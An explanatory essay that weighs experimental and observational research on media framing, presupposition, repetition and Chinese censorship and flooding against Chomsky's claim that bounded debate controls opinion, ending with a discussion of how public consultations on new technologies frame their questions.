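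An average of about three extra articles added about 13,000 posts to discussion of the broad policy area over six days. That is 62.7 percent of one day's volume, or roughly a tenth more discussion each day. Only about 570 of the extra posts were on the specific subject of the articles.

Many of the outlets, including *The Nation*, *In These Times* and *Truthout*, were well to the left of the mainstream, so the result is evidence that small dissenting publications can affect the national conversation. But King and colleagues chose the policy areas themselves and avoided weeks with major events planned, when three small articles would have had more competition. They also measured a burst of attention to familiar issues, and it may be harder to get people to discuss an issue that is missing from public debate.

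The experiment leaves the effect on opinion uncertain. By the end of the week, the balance of opinion in the posts had moved about 2.3 percentage points towards the articles' position. King and his co-authors did not design the experiment to measure this shift precisely, and they point out that it could have happened without anyone changing their mind. People who already agreed with the articles may have posted more.

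Anand, King and colleagues (2025) later tested individual opinions in *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets*. They worked with Focus Online, a large German news site, to show volunteers a copy of its home page. Some saw a top story truthfully reporting that crime in Germany had fallen for the fifth year in a row, while others saw one falsely reporting that it had risen for the fifth year in a row. As soon as readers tried to scroll or click, the page closed and three questions appeared.

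Of those who saw the true story, 68.5 percent said that crime had fallen, compared with 35.2 percent of those who saw the false one. But which version they read had almost no effect on how safe they said they felt walking alone after dark, or on whether they supported facial recognition in public places. Three other experiments, on unemployment, renewable energy and the gender pay gap, followed the same pattern. The four experiments had 15,232 participants in total. The false claims misled readers nearly as much when they appeared as sponsored content from an unknown site that the researchers had invented. On crime, the gap between readers of the true and false versions was 23.7 percentage points for the sponsored content and 33.3 for the news story.

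These results do not mean that news cannot change opinions. Readers saw one short item and answered within moments, so the factual question partly tested whether they remembered what they had just read. The opinion questions were also only loosely related to the facts, since somebody who learns that crime is rising may still dislike facial recognition. But the experiments give reason not to assume that people who absorb a claim from the news will also adopt the policy it seems to support.

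### What happens when viewers hear what their channel leaves out?

The political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla changed people's viewing for a month, which is a larger part of their news than a single headline. They told Picot in *Priority Theme Spotlight* that they used data from internet-connected televisions to find households that watched a lot of Fox News, a conservative channel, and very little of its more liberal rivals CNN and MSNBC. They then recruited people who were willing to watch CNN for money and randomly chose whom to pay.

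The experiment had 763 participants. According to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel*, 304 of them could earn $15 an hour for watching CNN instead of Fox, while the other 459 kept their usual viewing habits. The paid group had to pass quizzes on the programmes and answered an average of 12.4 out of 15 questions correctly. *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too* (Lempinen, 2022) reports that the paid group watched an average of 5.8 hours of CNN a week from 31 August to 25 September 2020. Before the experiment, participants had watched about 14 hours of Fox a week.

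Fox had concentrated on racial protests and said little about how the United States compared with other countries on COVID-19. CNN had given the pandemic far more time but said less than Fox about President Trump's successes, such as the agreements between Israel and two Arab states. Broockman and Kalla call this *partisan coverage filtering*. Each channel selects the facts that suit its side, so the two audiences learn different facts.

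Three days after the payments stopped, the paid group cared more about COVID-19 than the other group did and less about the issues Fox had emphasised. They were less likely to believe that Democrats were trying to steal the election with fraudulent postal votes, and more likely to support voting by mail. They rated Trump about 3 points lower on a "feeling thermometer", which normally runs from 0 to 100. They also became more doubtful that Fox would report it if Trump did something bad, though the effect was small (0.20 standard deviations). The researchers detected no change in how people voted.

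Lempinen says that the viewers' attitudes to policing, climate change and race were largely unchanged, and that they did not come to like CNN any better. A month of different news seems to have affected their beliefs about current events more than their general outlook. That is still notable, because they were committed partisans who had heard Trump attack CNN for years. The version of the study that Broockman and Kalla published in 2025, *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, found no sign that unwelcome news made viewers more extreme, according to the summary *Watching Opposing News Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*.

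Two months later, most of the paid viewers had gone back to Fox, and their opinions had largely gone back too. The news may have had only a superficial effect, or Fox's effect may have been strong enough to restore the old opinions within weeks. Broockman and Kalla favour the second explanation, that a partisan channel keeps replenishing its viewers' beliefs. To tell the two apart, a researcher would need a group who stopped watching CNN but did not return to Fox.

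The experiment supports the idea that leaving things out affects what people believe. It does not test whether premises shared by CNN and Fox also do so, because a viewer who switched channels would never hear anyone question them. Viewers who switched could also compare the channels and see that Fox had left things out. If every prominent outlet leaves out the same thing, viewers can't make that comparison unless they look abroad, as some Americans did before the Iraq War.

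*Influence of unknown media on public opinion* found that Americans tend to avoid unfamiliar local and foreign news outlets, but that when they do see coverage from these outlets, it can influence them about as much as coverage from established ones. If this is generally true, a view could remain rare because people seldom encounter it, even though many would find it persuasive.

### Frames

In the best-known framing experiment, everyone gets the same facts in different words. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. One group read about the number of people who would be saved, and another about the number who would die.

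| Wording | Certain option | Gamble | Chose the certain option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance of saving all 600, 2/3 chance of saving nobody | 72% |
| Deaths | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody will die, 2/3 chance that all 600 will die | 22% |

If 200 of the 600 survive, 400 die, so the two certain options are the same. The two gambles are also the same, each saving 200 people on average. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation was that people prefer to play safe when they think about gains but will take a risk to avoid a loss. In 2014, a large replication project led by Richard Klein repeated the experiment in 36 samples and found the effect again, at a little over half its original size.

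Political frames rarely differ only in wording. Calling a welfare programme "help for the poor" draws attention to a different feature of it than calling it "government spending". Someone could reasonably change their mind after considering a feature they had overlooked, so this kind of framing is closer to ordinary argument than to a verbal trick.

Whether a frame changes opinions also depends on who is speaking. In *On the Limits of Framing Effects* (2001), James Druckman had people read a statement about government help for the poor that stressed either humanitarian concerns or the cost. He attributed it to Colin Powell, a widely respected general, or to Jerry Springer, a television host whose show was famous for its fights. The frame changed opinions when the statement came from Powell but not when it came from Springer. In a later paper, Druckman found that framing effects were much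 weaker, and sometimes absent, among people who also heard the opposite frame or discussed the problem with people who had.

Dennis Chong and Druckman, in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), tested what happens when each side has a frame, as in most political disputes. One topic was a proposal to limit a city's growth. Supporters could argue that it would preserve open space, and opponents that it would make housing more expensive. The researchers classed arguments as strong or weak based on how effective other people had rated them beforehand. A strong frame on its own moved opinion considerably. When people read strong frames from both sides, their opinions were close to those of people who had read neither. A weak frame had less effect than a strong one even when it was repeated.

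These results support the view that open argument protects the public from manipulation. A government's flattering description of its war will do little to change opinion if credible opponents reach the same audience with a different one.

Experiments with competing frames do not refute Chomsky, because the frames may share a premise. Suppose some people read a hawk's argument that a war is winnable, others read a dove's argument that it is not, and a third group reads both. If the arguments are equally strong, the third group should end up with about the same opinions as if they had read nothing, and a researcher could conclude that competition had removed the framing effect. But the hawk and the dove both assumed that their country had a right to fight. Comparing these groups with each other cannot show what effect that assumption had. Comparing them with people who read nothing does not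 help much either, since those people have probably heard the same assumption for years.

To test bounded debate, the experiment needs another group, who read the hawk, the dove and a writer who denies that the country had any right to fight. If this group judges the war differently from people who read only the hawk and the dove, leaving out the third writer matters. Choosing that writer would be difficult. Chong and Druckman measured an argument's strength by asking people to rate it, and people may rate an argument low simply because it challenges something they have always assumed and is therefore unfamiliar. A researcher who dropped the argument as weak would be excluding it for much the same reason a newspaper editor might.

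The disease experiment shows how easily this can happen. Both versions offer people a choice between two programmes. The wording can change which one they choose, and reading both versions may correct for that, but neither version prompts them to ask why there isn't a third.

### Accepting a premise to keep the conversation going

Suppose a colleague arrives late and says, "I'm sorry, I had to take my cat to the vet." Even if you didn't know she had a cat, you probably wouldn't ask for proof. The philosopher David Lewis called this *accommodation* in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game* (1979). He compared a conversation to a game whose score includes whatever the speakers take for granted. A baseball score does not change to let a player walk to first base after only three balls, but when a remark in a conversation requires a presupposition, the others usually add it to the score so that the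 remark makes sense, unless somebody objects.

But people can add something to the score without believing it. Robert Stalnaker, who developed much of the modern theory of presupposition, distinguished between accepting a claim for the sake of a conversation and believing it. An atheist can discuss what God wanted from Abraham without becoming religious. Similarly, someone who opposes a war on principle can follow an argument over how to win it without conceding that it should be fought.

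Rae Langton and Caroline West, in *Scorekeeping in a Pornographic Language Game* (1999), argued that acceptance can nevertheless turn into belief. To make sense of some pornographic stories, readers have to take certain things about women for granted, and Langton and West thought readers might carry these assumptions over into real life. If that can happen with a story readers know is invented, it should happen at least as easily with a newspaper report presented as true. Experiments are needed to show whether it does happen.

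The theory does explain why people might leave a premise alone even when they doubt it. *ChatGPT for President! Presupposed content in politicians versus GPT-generated texts* (2025), which draws on the philosopher Marina Sbisà, describes challenging a presupposition as an uncooperative move. A guest on a television panel who answers "When will we win?" by asking what gives us the right to fight has not answered the question and may look evasive or rude, which is a reason to keep quiet. A viewer at home can reject the premise without embarrassing anyone. Accommodation therefore explains why participants in a debate leave its premises alone better than it explains why the audience believes them.

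### Do people check presupposed claims less carefully?

Some linguists think that presuppositions affect the audience too, by discouraging people from thinking. *The “exaptation” of linguistic implicit strategies* argues that a speaker can use presuppositions to introduce doubtful claims unnoticed. Presenting something as already known signals that it needs no attention, so the listener may accept a claim that would have looked suspicious if stated outright.

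In a classic study, *Leading Questions and the Eyewitness Report* (1975), the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus showed people a short film and then asked some of them about things that had not been in it. One group got direct questions, such as "Did you see a school bus in the film?" Another got questions that took the bus for granted, such as "Did you see the children getting on the school bus?" A week later, everyone answered the direct questions. Averaged over five false details, 29 percent of people who had been asked the presupposing questions said they had seen the detail, compared with 16 percent of those who had been asked the direct questions and 8 percent of those who had been asked neither.

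This is weaker evidence than it looks that presuppositions can create lasting false beliefs. As Giunta, Roccaforte and colleagues (2025) point out in *Presupposition*, the direct question makes people think about the bus, while the other makes them think about the children. People may have missed the mistake because their attention was elsewhere, whether or not the sentence presupposed it. One group also saw the same questions twice, while the other saw a new version the second time.

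The "Moses illusion" has a similar weakness. In 1981, Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Many answered "two", although they knew that the Ark was Noah's. The question presupposes that Moses took the animals, but Erickson and Mattson did not compare it with a sentence that asserted this. Later researchers found that people noticed the mistake more often in "It was Moses who took two animals of each kind on the Ark" than in "It was two animals of each kind that Moses took on the Ark". Only the first sentence makes Moses the main point, so the illusion may depend on whether a sentence draws attention to the false part.

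Giunta and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations. They showed 86 Italian students a cartoon about a cat causing trouble in a bathroom while its owner showers. The students then heard statements about it, some of them false, and answered "true", "false" or "I don't know". In the cartoon, for example, the cat chewed toothbrushes, but there were no combs. Some students heard that "the cat did not like the combs", which presupposes that there were combs, while others heard explicitly that there were combs and that the cat did not like them. The researchers also varied which word the speaker stressed, so that the false detail was sometimes the main point of the sentence and sometimes in the background.

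A correct answer scored 1, "I don't know" scored 0 and a wrong answer scored −1. For false objects such as the combs, the average score was about 0.3 lower when the sentence presupposed the object than when it asserted it. Stressing the word made almost no difference, which counts against the idea that people miss presupposed mistakes only because the sentence draws their attention to something else.

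The effect was less clear a week later, when all the students judged plain assertions, such as "There were combs." For false events, such as the cat scratching its nose, students who had heard the presupposing version still scored 0.2 to 0.25 lower. For false objects, those who had heard the word in the background scored about 0.18 lower, a difference that could be due to chance, and those who had heard it stressed did no worse. Direct assertion had also misled people, and students who had been told directly that the objects existed were now, on average, wrong slightly more often than right.

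Giunta and colleagues (2026), in *Presupposition, assertion, and epistemic vigilance across development*, have since studied the question in children. They treat it as established that adults are less likely to detect a falsehood when a speaker presupposes it. This fairly summarizes the immediate results, but there is much less evidence on lasting memory.

It is also unclear why the effect occurs. If people skim over presuppositions, they should read them quickly. They do when the context has already supplied the information, but they tend to slow down when a presupposition is new to them, which suggests that they are doing extra work to fit it into their understanding of the sentence. They could do this without asking whether the sentence is true.

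Müller (2024), in *The epistemic pragmatics of presupposition effects*, argues that linguists have exaggerated the manipulative power of presuppositions. She distinguishes between going along with a presupposition knowingly and doing so without noticing, and points out that even an unnoticed presupposition may not change what people believe. Somebody who answers "two" to the question about Moses does not usually come to believe that Moses built the Ark. The danger Chomsky has in mind arises only when people absorb a presupposition without noticing and then believe it.

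So people probably do scrutinize presupposed claims less, at least when the claims are minor details they have no particular reason to doubt. This may not extend to claims such as a country's right to wage war, because the students had nothing at stake and no earlier opinion about the combs in the cartoon, while most citizens have some opinion about their country. A listener who strongly disagrees with a presupposition may notice it at once, as many Americans would notice a reference to "the American attack on South Vietnam".

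Chomsky's premises also differ from the combs because they are not new. Accommodation means accepting something that a speaker takes for granted and that the listener had not already known or accepted. A reader who already thinks the United States was defending South Vietnam has nothing to accommodate, so the phrase "the defense of South Vietnam" can only keep that belief in place. Experiments with invented details cannot measure that effect.

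### How long do the effects last?

Repetition is the most likely reason that people keep believing a shared premise. In 1977 Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino asked people to rate how likely various statements were to be true, and asked again two and four weeks later. People gave higher ratings to statements they had seen before, whether or not these were true. Later experiments have found the same effect even for statements that contradict what people know. If every article assumes that a war is defensive, readers will see that assumption far more often than any single argument for or against the war.

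Researchers have measured the lasting effects of arguments better than those of premises. In *The Long-Lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (2018), Alexander Coppock, Emily Ekins and David Kirby had people read a single opinion article. About half the immediate effect on their views remained after ten days, and most of that remained after a month. The articles argued openly for a policy, which may be why they changed opinions and Anand and colleagues' news items did not.

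In a 2010 paper on the same kinds of frames, Chong and Druckman found that opposing frames no longer cancelled out when people heard them weeks apart. The effect of the earlier frame had often faded by then, so people tended to go with whichever one they had heard last. In real debates, the side that can keep repeating its argument has an advantage that would not show up in a single laboratory session.

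A new source of news can change some votes over several years. In *The Fox News Effect* (2007), Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan compared towns whose cable companies had added Fox News by 2000 with towns whose companies had not. They estimated that the channel raised the Republican share of the 2000 presidential vote by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points. An effect of that size can decide a close election, and may have done so in Florida that year, but it falls far short of controlling what a population thinks.

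Together, the experiments support a weaker version of the claim that limits on debate shape what people think. News coverage clearly affects which issues people consider important and which facts they know. It also affects their opinions, usually by a few points, and the effect shrinks when they hear a credible opponent or go back to their usual sources. But a changed survey answer doesn't show that a belief will last. Nearly all of this evidence is also about claims that some prominent source disputed. For premises that every prominent source shares, the best evidence is indirect. People are less likely to notice a mistake when it is presupposed, and they tend to believe what they have often heard.

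The effect of a shared premise could be larger than any of these experiments suggest, because nobody argues the other side and the exposure never stops. It could also be close to zero, if the press merely repeats what people learned at school or from their parents. Researchers can't keep a premise out of a country's news for ten years, but they can give people a few weeks of news in which respected writers dispute it. If many readers changed their minds and still held the new view months later, that would suggest the old belief had survived largely because they had seldom heard it challenged.

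## Does limited debate control opinion better than censorship?

Censors also stop people from challenging official premises, and they do it more directly than editors do. But Chomsky endorsed Otero's judgement that totalitarian thought control, as in the Soviet Union, is "far less effective" than the democratic kind, because people can recognise official doctrine as propaganda.

"Effective" could mean that people believe the doctrine or only that they obey. The economist Timur Kuran argued in *Now Out of Never* (1991) that many East Europeans had hidden their opposition to communism without knowing how many others shared it, which would help explain why their governments fell so suddenly in 1989. That supports Chomsky if effective control requires belief. But those governments had lasted about forty years, so a regime can survive for a long time on obedience without much belief.

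### What would a fair comparison need?

A fair comparison would need similar populations, and Americans and Russians in 1986 differed in far more than their press. Germany offers a closer comparison. Most East Germans could watch West German television, but people around Dresden could not receive it. Holger Kern and Jens Hainmueller found in *Opium for the Masses* (2009) that East Germans who could watch it were more satisfied with their government than those who could not, perhaps because it entertained them. This is evidence against the assumption that censorship always helps a regime, but both groups lived under the same dictatorship, so the study does not directly compare censorship with limited debate.

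A fair comparison also needs a measure of belief that fear does not distort. Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested whether fear distorted the answers of about 1,800 students at two Beijing universities. Half of the students read four harmless statements and said how many they agreed with, but not which ones. The other half did the same with a fifth statement added, "I completely trust the central government of China". The difference between the two groups' average counts gives the share who agreed with the added statement, and it implied that 69.7 percent did not completely trust the government. When the first half were asked directly, 68.9 percent rejected the statement, so fear seems to have made little difference. However, students at elite universities in 2015 may have been less afraid than other Chinese people, and someone who does not trust a government completely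 may still trust it a good deal.

Finally, researchers have to distinguish people who believe the official view from people who only repeat it. Chen and Yang asked students to predict China's economic growth and stock market performance, and paid up to $3 for a close guess. A student who repeated an official forecast without believing it would expect to earn less.

### What do Chinese censors remove?

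China is the best-studied case, and its censors allow more criticism than outsiders might expect. King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, collected about 3.7 million posts from 1,382 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011. The posts covered 85 topics, from the dissident artist Ai Weiwei to a popular video game. Software copied the posts before the censors had read them and later checked which had been removed. Censors removed about 13 percent, usually within a day.

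The researchers found 87 sudden bursts of discussion and identified the event behind each. When the event was a protest or involved someone who had organised protests, the share of posts censors removed was on average 27 percentage points higher than at other times. When it was a government policy, the share was 1 point lower, and for other news it was 4 points lower. Censors removed posts about protests whether they supported or attacked the government. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan, they removed a false rumour that iodised salt protects people from radiation, which had sent crowds to the shops in Zhejiang province. They also removed pornography and criticism of the censors themselves.

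To guard against unnoticed differences between posts about protests and other posts, King, Pan and Roberts (2014) ran an experiment, reported in *Reverse-Engineering Censorship in China*. Their assistants wrote 1,200 posts and submitted them through 200 accounts on 100 sites, choosing at random which account would publish which kind of post. Criticism of the state and its leaders routinely appeared, but posts about collective action were much more likely to be censored, whether they supported or opposed the government.

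This is very different from the Soviet Union that Chomsky describes. King and his colleagues suggest that the central government finds complaints useful because they show which local officials are doing badly. They argue that everyone has grievances under an unelected government and one more does it little harm, but that people are more dangerous to it when they learn that others are already protesting.

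But someone can attack a mayor or a housing policy in a post and still take for granted that the Communist Party should rule, much as doves attacked the conduct of the Vietnam War without questioning the right to fight it. The researchers sorted posts by whether they criticised the state, its leaders or its policies, which does not separate writers who accept one-party rule from those who reject it. China may therefore allow some bounded debate, which would make it a poor example of pure suppression.

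The 2013 study also missed posts that software blocked before they appeared, and posts that people were too frightened to write. King and colleagues thought violence, threats and the resulting self-censorship were probably its most important omissions.

### Changing the subject

The Chinese government also adds posts. Journalists and scholars had long believed that it paid people to pose as ordinary users and argue with its critics. Chinese users called these commenters the "50-cent party", after the fee they supposedly earned for each post. In December 2014 an anonymous blogger released emails from the propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district of about 470,000 people in south-eastern China. King, Pan and Roberts extracted 43,757 fabricated posts from these emails for their 2017 paper, *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*. Government employees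 had written nearly all of the posts, and the researchers found no sign that anyone had received the 50-cent fee.

The posts contained almost no argument. In a random sample of 200, the researchers found none that defended the government against a critic or taunted a foreign country. About 80 percent of all the posts were what they call cheerleading, such as praise for revolutionary martyrs or "I love China". They looked for similar accounts in 100 other counties and found the same pattern, with 64 percent cheerleading and about 4 percent argument. As a check, they sent private messages asking the owners of such accounts whether they had experience of "public opinion guidance", the official term for this work. Of those who replied, 59 percent said yes. So did 57 percent of the commenters named in the leak, but only 19 percent of a random sample of other users.

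The posts also came in bursts. After riots in Shanshan, in Xinjiang, the Zhanggong office sent an email at 5.30 pm highlighting posts that called the riots terrorism. By 8 pm it was telling its superiors that it had produced hundreds of posts on subjects such as local economic development. The researchers estimate that the government fabricates about 448 million posts a year nationally. This figure is rough because they assumed that the rest of China resembles one district.

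King and colleagues think the commenters avoid argument because answering critics keeps people discussing the subject, while changing the subject may end the discussion. This partly fits Schattschneider's view that attention to one conflict leaves less for the others. It fits Chomsky's view less well, because the government could stage lively arguments but mostly chooses not to. That choice does not prove that distraction works better, and the researchers could not measure how much the posts distracted anyone.

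The government's response to this research supports Chomsky more directly. *Global Times*, a state newspaper, answered an early draft with an editorial saying that Chinese society generally agreed on the need for public opinion guidance. Among comments on the newspaper's site that took a position, 82 percent were supportive. On Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter, 30 percent were supportive and 63 percent critical. People who comment on an editorial are not typical of the public, but many of these commenters recognised official guidance and disliked it.

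### Inconvenience and backfire

In *China is weaponizing online distraction* (The Monkey Cage, 2018), Roberts distinguishes three methods of censorship. Fear means punishing people for what they say. Friction makes information harder to reach, such as by slowing a website or lowering it in search results. Flooding buries information under other material. She says the Chinese government still uses fear against journalists and activists, but cannot credibly threaten everyone online. For most people it relies on friction and flooding, which they may not notice. Her book *Censored* compares this to a tax on information, because people can still get the information if they spend enough time or money.

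Censorship can work even when it makes information only slightly harder to reach. Twitter is blocked in mainland China but not in Hong Kong, and in 2014 mainland users could reach it only with a virtual private network (VPN), a service that routes their traffic through a computer abroad. Hobbs and Roberts (2017), in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, estimate that about 1.7 percent of Hong Kong's internet users posted on Twitter each day, 65 times the mainland's 0.026 percent, even though VPNs were legal and fairly cheap.

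Friction failed when the Chinese government suddenly applied it to something people used every day. On 29 September 2014, three days after large protests began in Hong Kong, the government blocked the photo-sharing service Instagram. In Hobbs and Roberts's sample, the number of people posting to Instagram from the mainland each day fell from an average of 6,368 to 3,376. Those who still posted must have been using VPNs. One VPN app, VPN Express, rose overnight from 1,229th to sixth place among iPhone downloads in China.

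VPNs also gave people access to everything else the government had blocked. Sign-ups to Twitter from the mainland rose more than sixfold on the day of the block. Twitter use did not jump in Hong Kong, which suggests that the protests did not cause the rise. Almost 80 percent of the accounts the new users first followed belonged to people in entertainment, the arts or sport. But by their second day, the new users were mentioning Hong Kong politics about as often as established users. Views also rose for blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia pages, including pages on the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests.

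Hobbs and Roberts call this a *gateway effect*, as distinct from the "Streisand effect", in which banning something makes people want it more. Instagram did not become more popular, and its users seem to have wanted only to keep using it. Hobbs and Roberts expect gateway effects mainly when a block is sudden, the blocked service has no good substitute and the government is unlikely to punish people for getting round the block. The Chinese government was more gradual with Google, slowing it down for years before blocking it completely in 2014. It also made VPNs harder to use in the months after the Instagram block, though Hobbs and Roberts could not tell whether the block was the reason.

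The Instagram case supports Chomsky's view that people resist control more when they can see it. It does not support the idea that lively debate is what hides the control, because a slow website can hide it too.

### Free internet access for students in Beijing

If people in a censored country know that the official news is propaganda, many of them should want to read something else. Chen and Yang tested this by giving some of the students in their study a free 18-month subscription to a service that bypassed the censorship. They left out 331 students who already had one.

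Only 55 percent of the students given only the subscription activated it. Among students who won a free video-streaming account at the same time, 86 percent activated that account. The students who actively used the uncensored connection spent their time on Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter, and fewer than 5 percent of them looked at foreign news sites more than twice a week.

The researchers encouraged another group to read foreign news. For two months they sent newsletters describing blocked news sites, which had little effect. For the next two months they sent four quizzes, each paying $2.50 for an answer that students could find on the front page of the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*. Reading rose to an average of 5.6 minutes a week among those who had activated the service, and it stayed up until the experiment ended, more than a year after the last quiz. Reading more than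 doubled in the week when the Panama Papers, a leak about offshore companies, became news, so the students seem to have looked for stories that the Chinese press left out.

Chen and Yang doubt that fear explains the earlier lack of interest, since $2.50 would hardly persuade a frightened person to read a banned newspaper. Students already knew that foreign news sites existed, or could have learned it from the newsletters, but apparently they had not realised how much they were missing.

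The reading changed what the students believed. SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary from a Stanford research centre, reports that these students had 21.3 percent less trust in the Chinese government than students without access and were 64 percent more likely to plan on graduate school abroad. They also made more pessimistic predictions about the economy, with money at stake, but were no more likely to plan to protest. On an index combining all the outcomes, the median student moved from the 47th percentile to the 55th, which is a moderate change, though a large one for a few minutes of reading a week.

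These results count against Otero's idea that recognisable propaganda "helps free the mind". Most of the students did not fully trust the government before the experiment, yet hardly any looked for foreign news when it became free. Someone can know that a newspaper leaves things out without knowing what it leaves out. Chen and Yang conclude that the students were partly aware of the censorship but could not fully correct for it. If so, censorship can shape what people sincerely believe, even when they distrust the censor.

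A defender of Chomsky could reply that most students didn't read foreign news because they weren't interested in it, much as an American might never look for a view that the major networks leave out. But censorship contributed to that lack of interest. The students had grown up with the Chinese government blocking foreign news sites, and they came to value those sites only after using one.

Broockman and Kalla's Fox News viewers mostly returned to their old channel and opinions, while the Chinese students in this experiment kept reading. The difference could mean that limits people choose for themselves are harder to shift than limits a state imposes, which is close to what Chomsky believes. But it could also reflect who took part and what they were given, because the Americans already had firm opinions about CNN, while the students were young and most were discovering a new source. Giving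 Chinese readers a second familiar state newspaper would be closer to what Broockman and Kalla did.

Chen and Yang also simulated giving free access to a much larger share of students, and the censorship still worked. News spread slowly, since having a roommate who had read about a sensitive event made a student only 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly. The censorship failed when every student got both free access and the encouragement, because enough of them then read foreign news to inform the rest.

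### Why do rulers choose subtler methods?

The economist Sergei Guriev and the political scientist Daniel Treisman argue in *Informational Autocrats* (2019) that many modern dictators rely less on terror than their predecessors. These rulers try to convince the public that they are competent, imitate democratic institutions and conceal the repression they still use. If rulers who could use more force prefer to manipulate information, their preference is some evidence that manipulation works.

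A government's choice of manipulation over violence is weak evidence that manipulation controls opinion better. A dictator may avoid mass violence because it frightens off investors or brings sanctions. Democratic governments have even less choice because, as Roberts points out, laws protecting free speech restrict their use of fear and friction, which leaves flooding. A government that cannot jail its critics will use subtler methods whether or not they work better.

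Guriev and Treisman also find that the informed elite in these dictatorships tends to see through the ruler's image more than the general public. Chomsky expects the reverse in the United States. Both could be right, since educated Americans may have less reason to resent their system. But this difference means that evidence about modern dictators does not easily apply to his account of democracy.

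These dictators still censor their informed critics or buy them off. The Chinese government uses distraction while also deleting posts, blocking websites and arresting activists, and each method may depend on the others. Cheerleading may be enough to change the subject after a riot only because censors are removing posts about the riot at the same time. The Chinese studies can therefore show that subtle methods are useful to a government that also has crude ones, but not how well the subtle methods would work alone, as they must in Chomsky's account of the United States.

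None of these studies directly compares bounded debate with censorship, but a small experiment could begin to. Researchers could choose a distant conflict that participants know little about and a premise about it, such as one country's right to send troops. One group would read a lively argument between writers who all assume the premise. Another would read a single official account that states it, and a third would read the same account with a notice that the authorities had removed other articles. If Chomsky is right, the first group should accept the premise most readily and be the slowest to give it up when someone later challenges it. The experiment could not reproduce the fear of arrest, so it would test his claim about belief but would not measure obedience.

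## Which questions was the public asked about earlier technologies?

People arguing in a newspaper or a parliament seldom state the premises they share. Official public consultations are easier to examine, because a sponsor has to decide beforehand what to ask. Critics complain that sponsors usually ask whether a new technology is safe, but not who needs it, who will own it or whether to go ahead with it.

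### "Is it safe?"

The British sociologist Brian Wynne has argued for decades, including in *Public Engagement as a Means of Restoring Public Trust in Science* (2006), that scientific institutions treat public questions as scientific ones and then choose which risks count. In the nuclear debates of the 1970s, experts compared the risk of dying from a power station's routine radiation with the risk of dying while driving or cycling, and found that the radiation risk was smaller. The comparison left out uranium mining, long-lived waste, nuclear weapons, civil liberties and how many more stations would follow. Someone who feared the spread of weapons could accept the experts' figure and still oppose nuclear power, but the experts tended to conclude that she had misunderstood the figure.

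Wynne calls this explanation of opposition the *deficit model*, because it attributes disagreement to a lack of knowledge. People often do lack scientific knowledge. In European surveys of the 1990s, more than 30 percent of people seemed to think that genetically modified (GM) tomatoes contain genes and ordinary ones don't. Wynne accepts that the public is ignorant of much science but denies that ignorance explains its opposition.

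When a company applies to sell a product, regulators don't ask whether it is needed. They assume that it has some benefit, since somebody wants to sell it, and assess only the risks. Wynne thinks nobody intends to exclude the question of need, much as Herman and Chomsky say that the news filters they describe work without a plan.

Wynne also cites interviews and discussion groups in which people could raise whatever they liked. They worried less about the risks that scientists had described than about effects nobody had predicted. Most wanted officials to admit that surprises were likely, plan for them, and allow a debate about the interests and purposes behind the research, but did not want to stop the technology. Such groups can show that a concern exists but not how common it is, and a friendly moderator may encourage broad answers. Still, Phil Macnaghten and Jason Chilvers later compared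 17 British public dialogues on science and found that the purposes of research were one of several recurring concerns.

By 2004 the British government had promised to hold such debates "upstream", before a technology was ready for sale. It wrote in its plan that technologies "may be held back by public scepticism", and it offered forums on their ethical, health, safety and environmental impacts. Calling these debates "safety-only" is therefore a slight exaggeration. Wynne objects to the word "impacts" because discussing a technology's impacts presupposes that the technology will arrive.

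In *"Opening Up" and "Closing Down"*, Andy Stirling (2008), who studies science policy at the University of Sussex, classifies consultations and other assessments of a technology by what they produce. An assessment closes debate down if it ends in a single verdict, and opens it up if it sets out several courses of action and the assumptions that favour each.

Stirling explains his reasoning most clearly in *Opening Up the Politics of Knowledge and Power in Bioscience* (2012). A regulator might ask of a new crop "Do we need this?", "What would be best?" or "What would be safe enough?", or might ask only whether it is worse than the worst current practice. The same crop can pass one of these tests and fail another. Better data will not always settle whether the crop is acceptable, because people disagree about what counts as harm. One person may be thinking of human health, another of small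 farmers' livelihoods and a third of who controls the seed.

Stirling adds that choosing one technology makes others less likely. Seed companies prefer hybrid and patented GM varieties partly because they can keep charging for them, so they have less reason to develop seed that farmers could select and reproduce themselves. Regulators cannot learn this from a safety review of a patented crop, because nobody has submitted the alternative for approval. He doesn't think inviting the public solves the problem either, because a citizens' panel that has to reach a consensus can close down debate as firmly as a committee of toxicologists.

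### What can a regulator answer?

Regulators can reasonably reply that a company needs to know in advance what evidence to supply, and that a court needs to be able to check the decision. Companies and courts can work with the question of whether a crop causes allergies, but there is no agreed test of whether a country needs the crop. An agency that ruled on need might also end up protecting established firms from new competitors. In slides published by the European Food Safety Authority, Stirling lists similar objections to the precautionary principle, which allows regulators to act against a serious threat before the science is settled. Critics call the principle ambiguous as a rule, arbitrary in law and unable to supply the neat figures that officials need to justify a decision.

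Regulators also have to stay within their legal powers. Under the European Union's 2001 directive on GM organisms, a government could refuse a crop because it threatened health or the environment, but not because voters disliked the company that owned it. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel ruled against several national bans in Europe because the governments had not based them on proper risk assessments.

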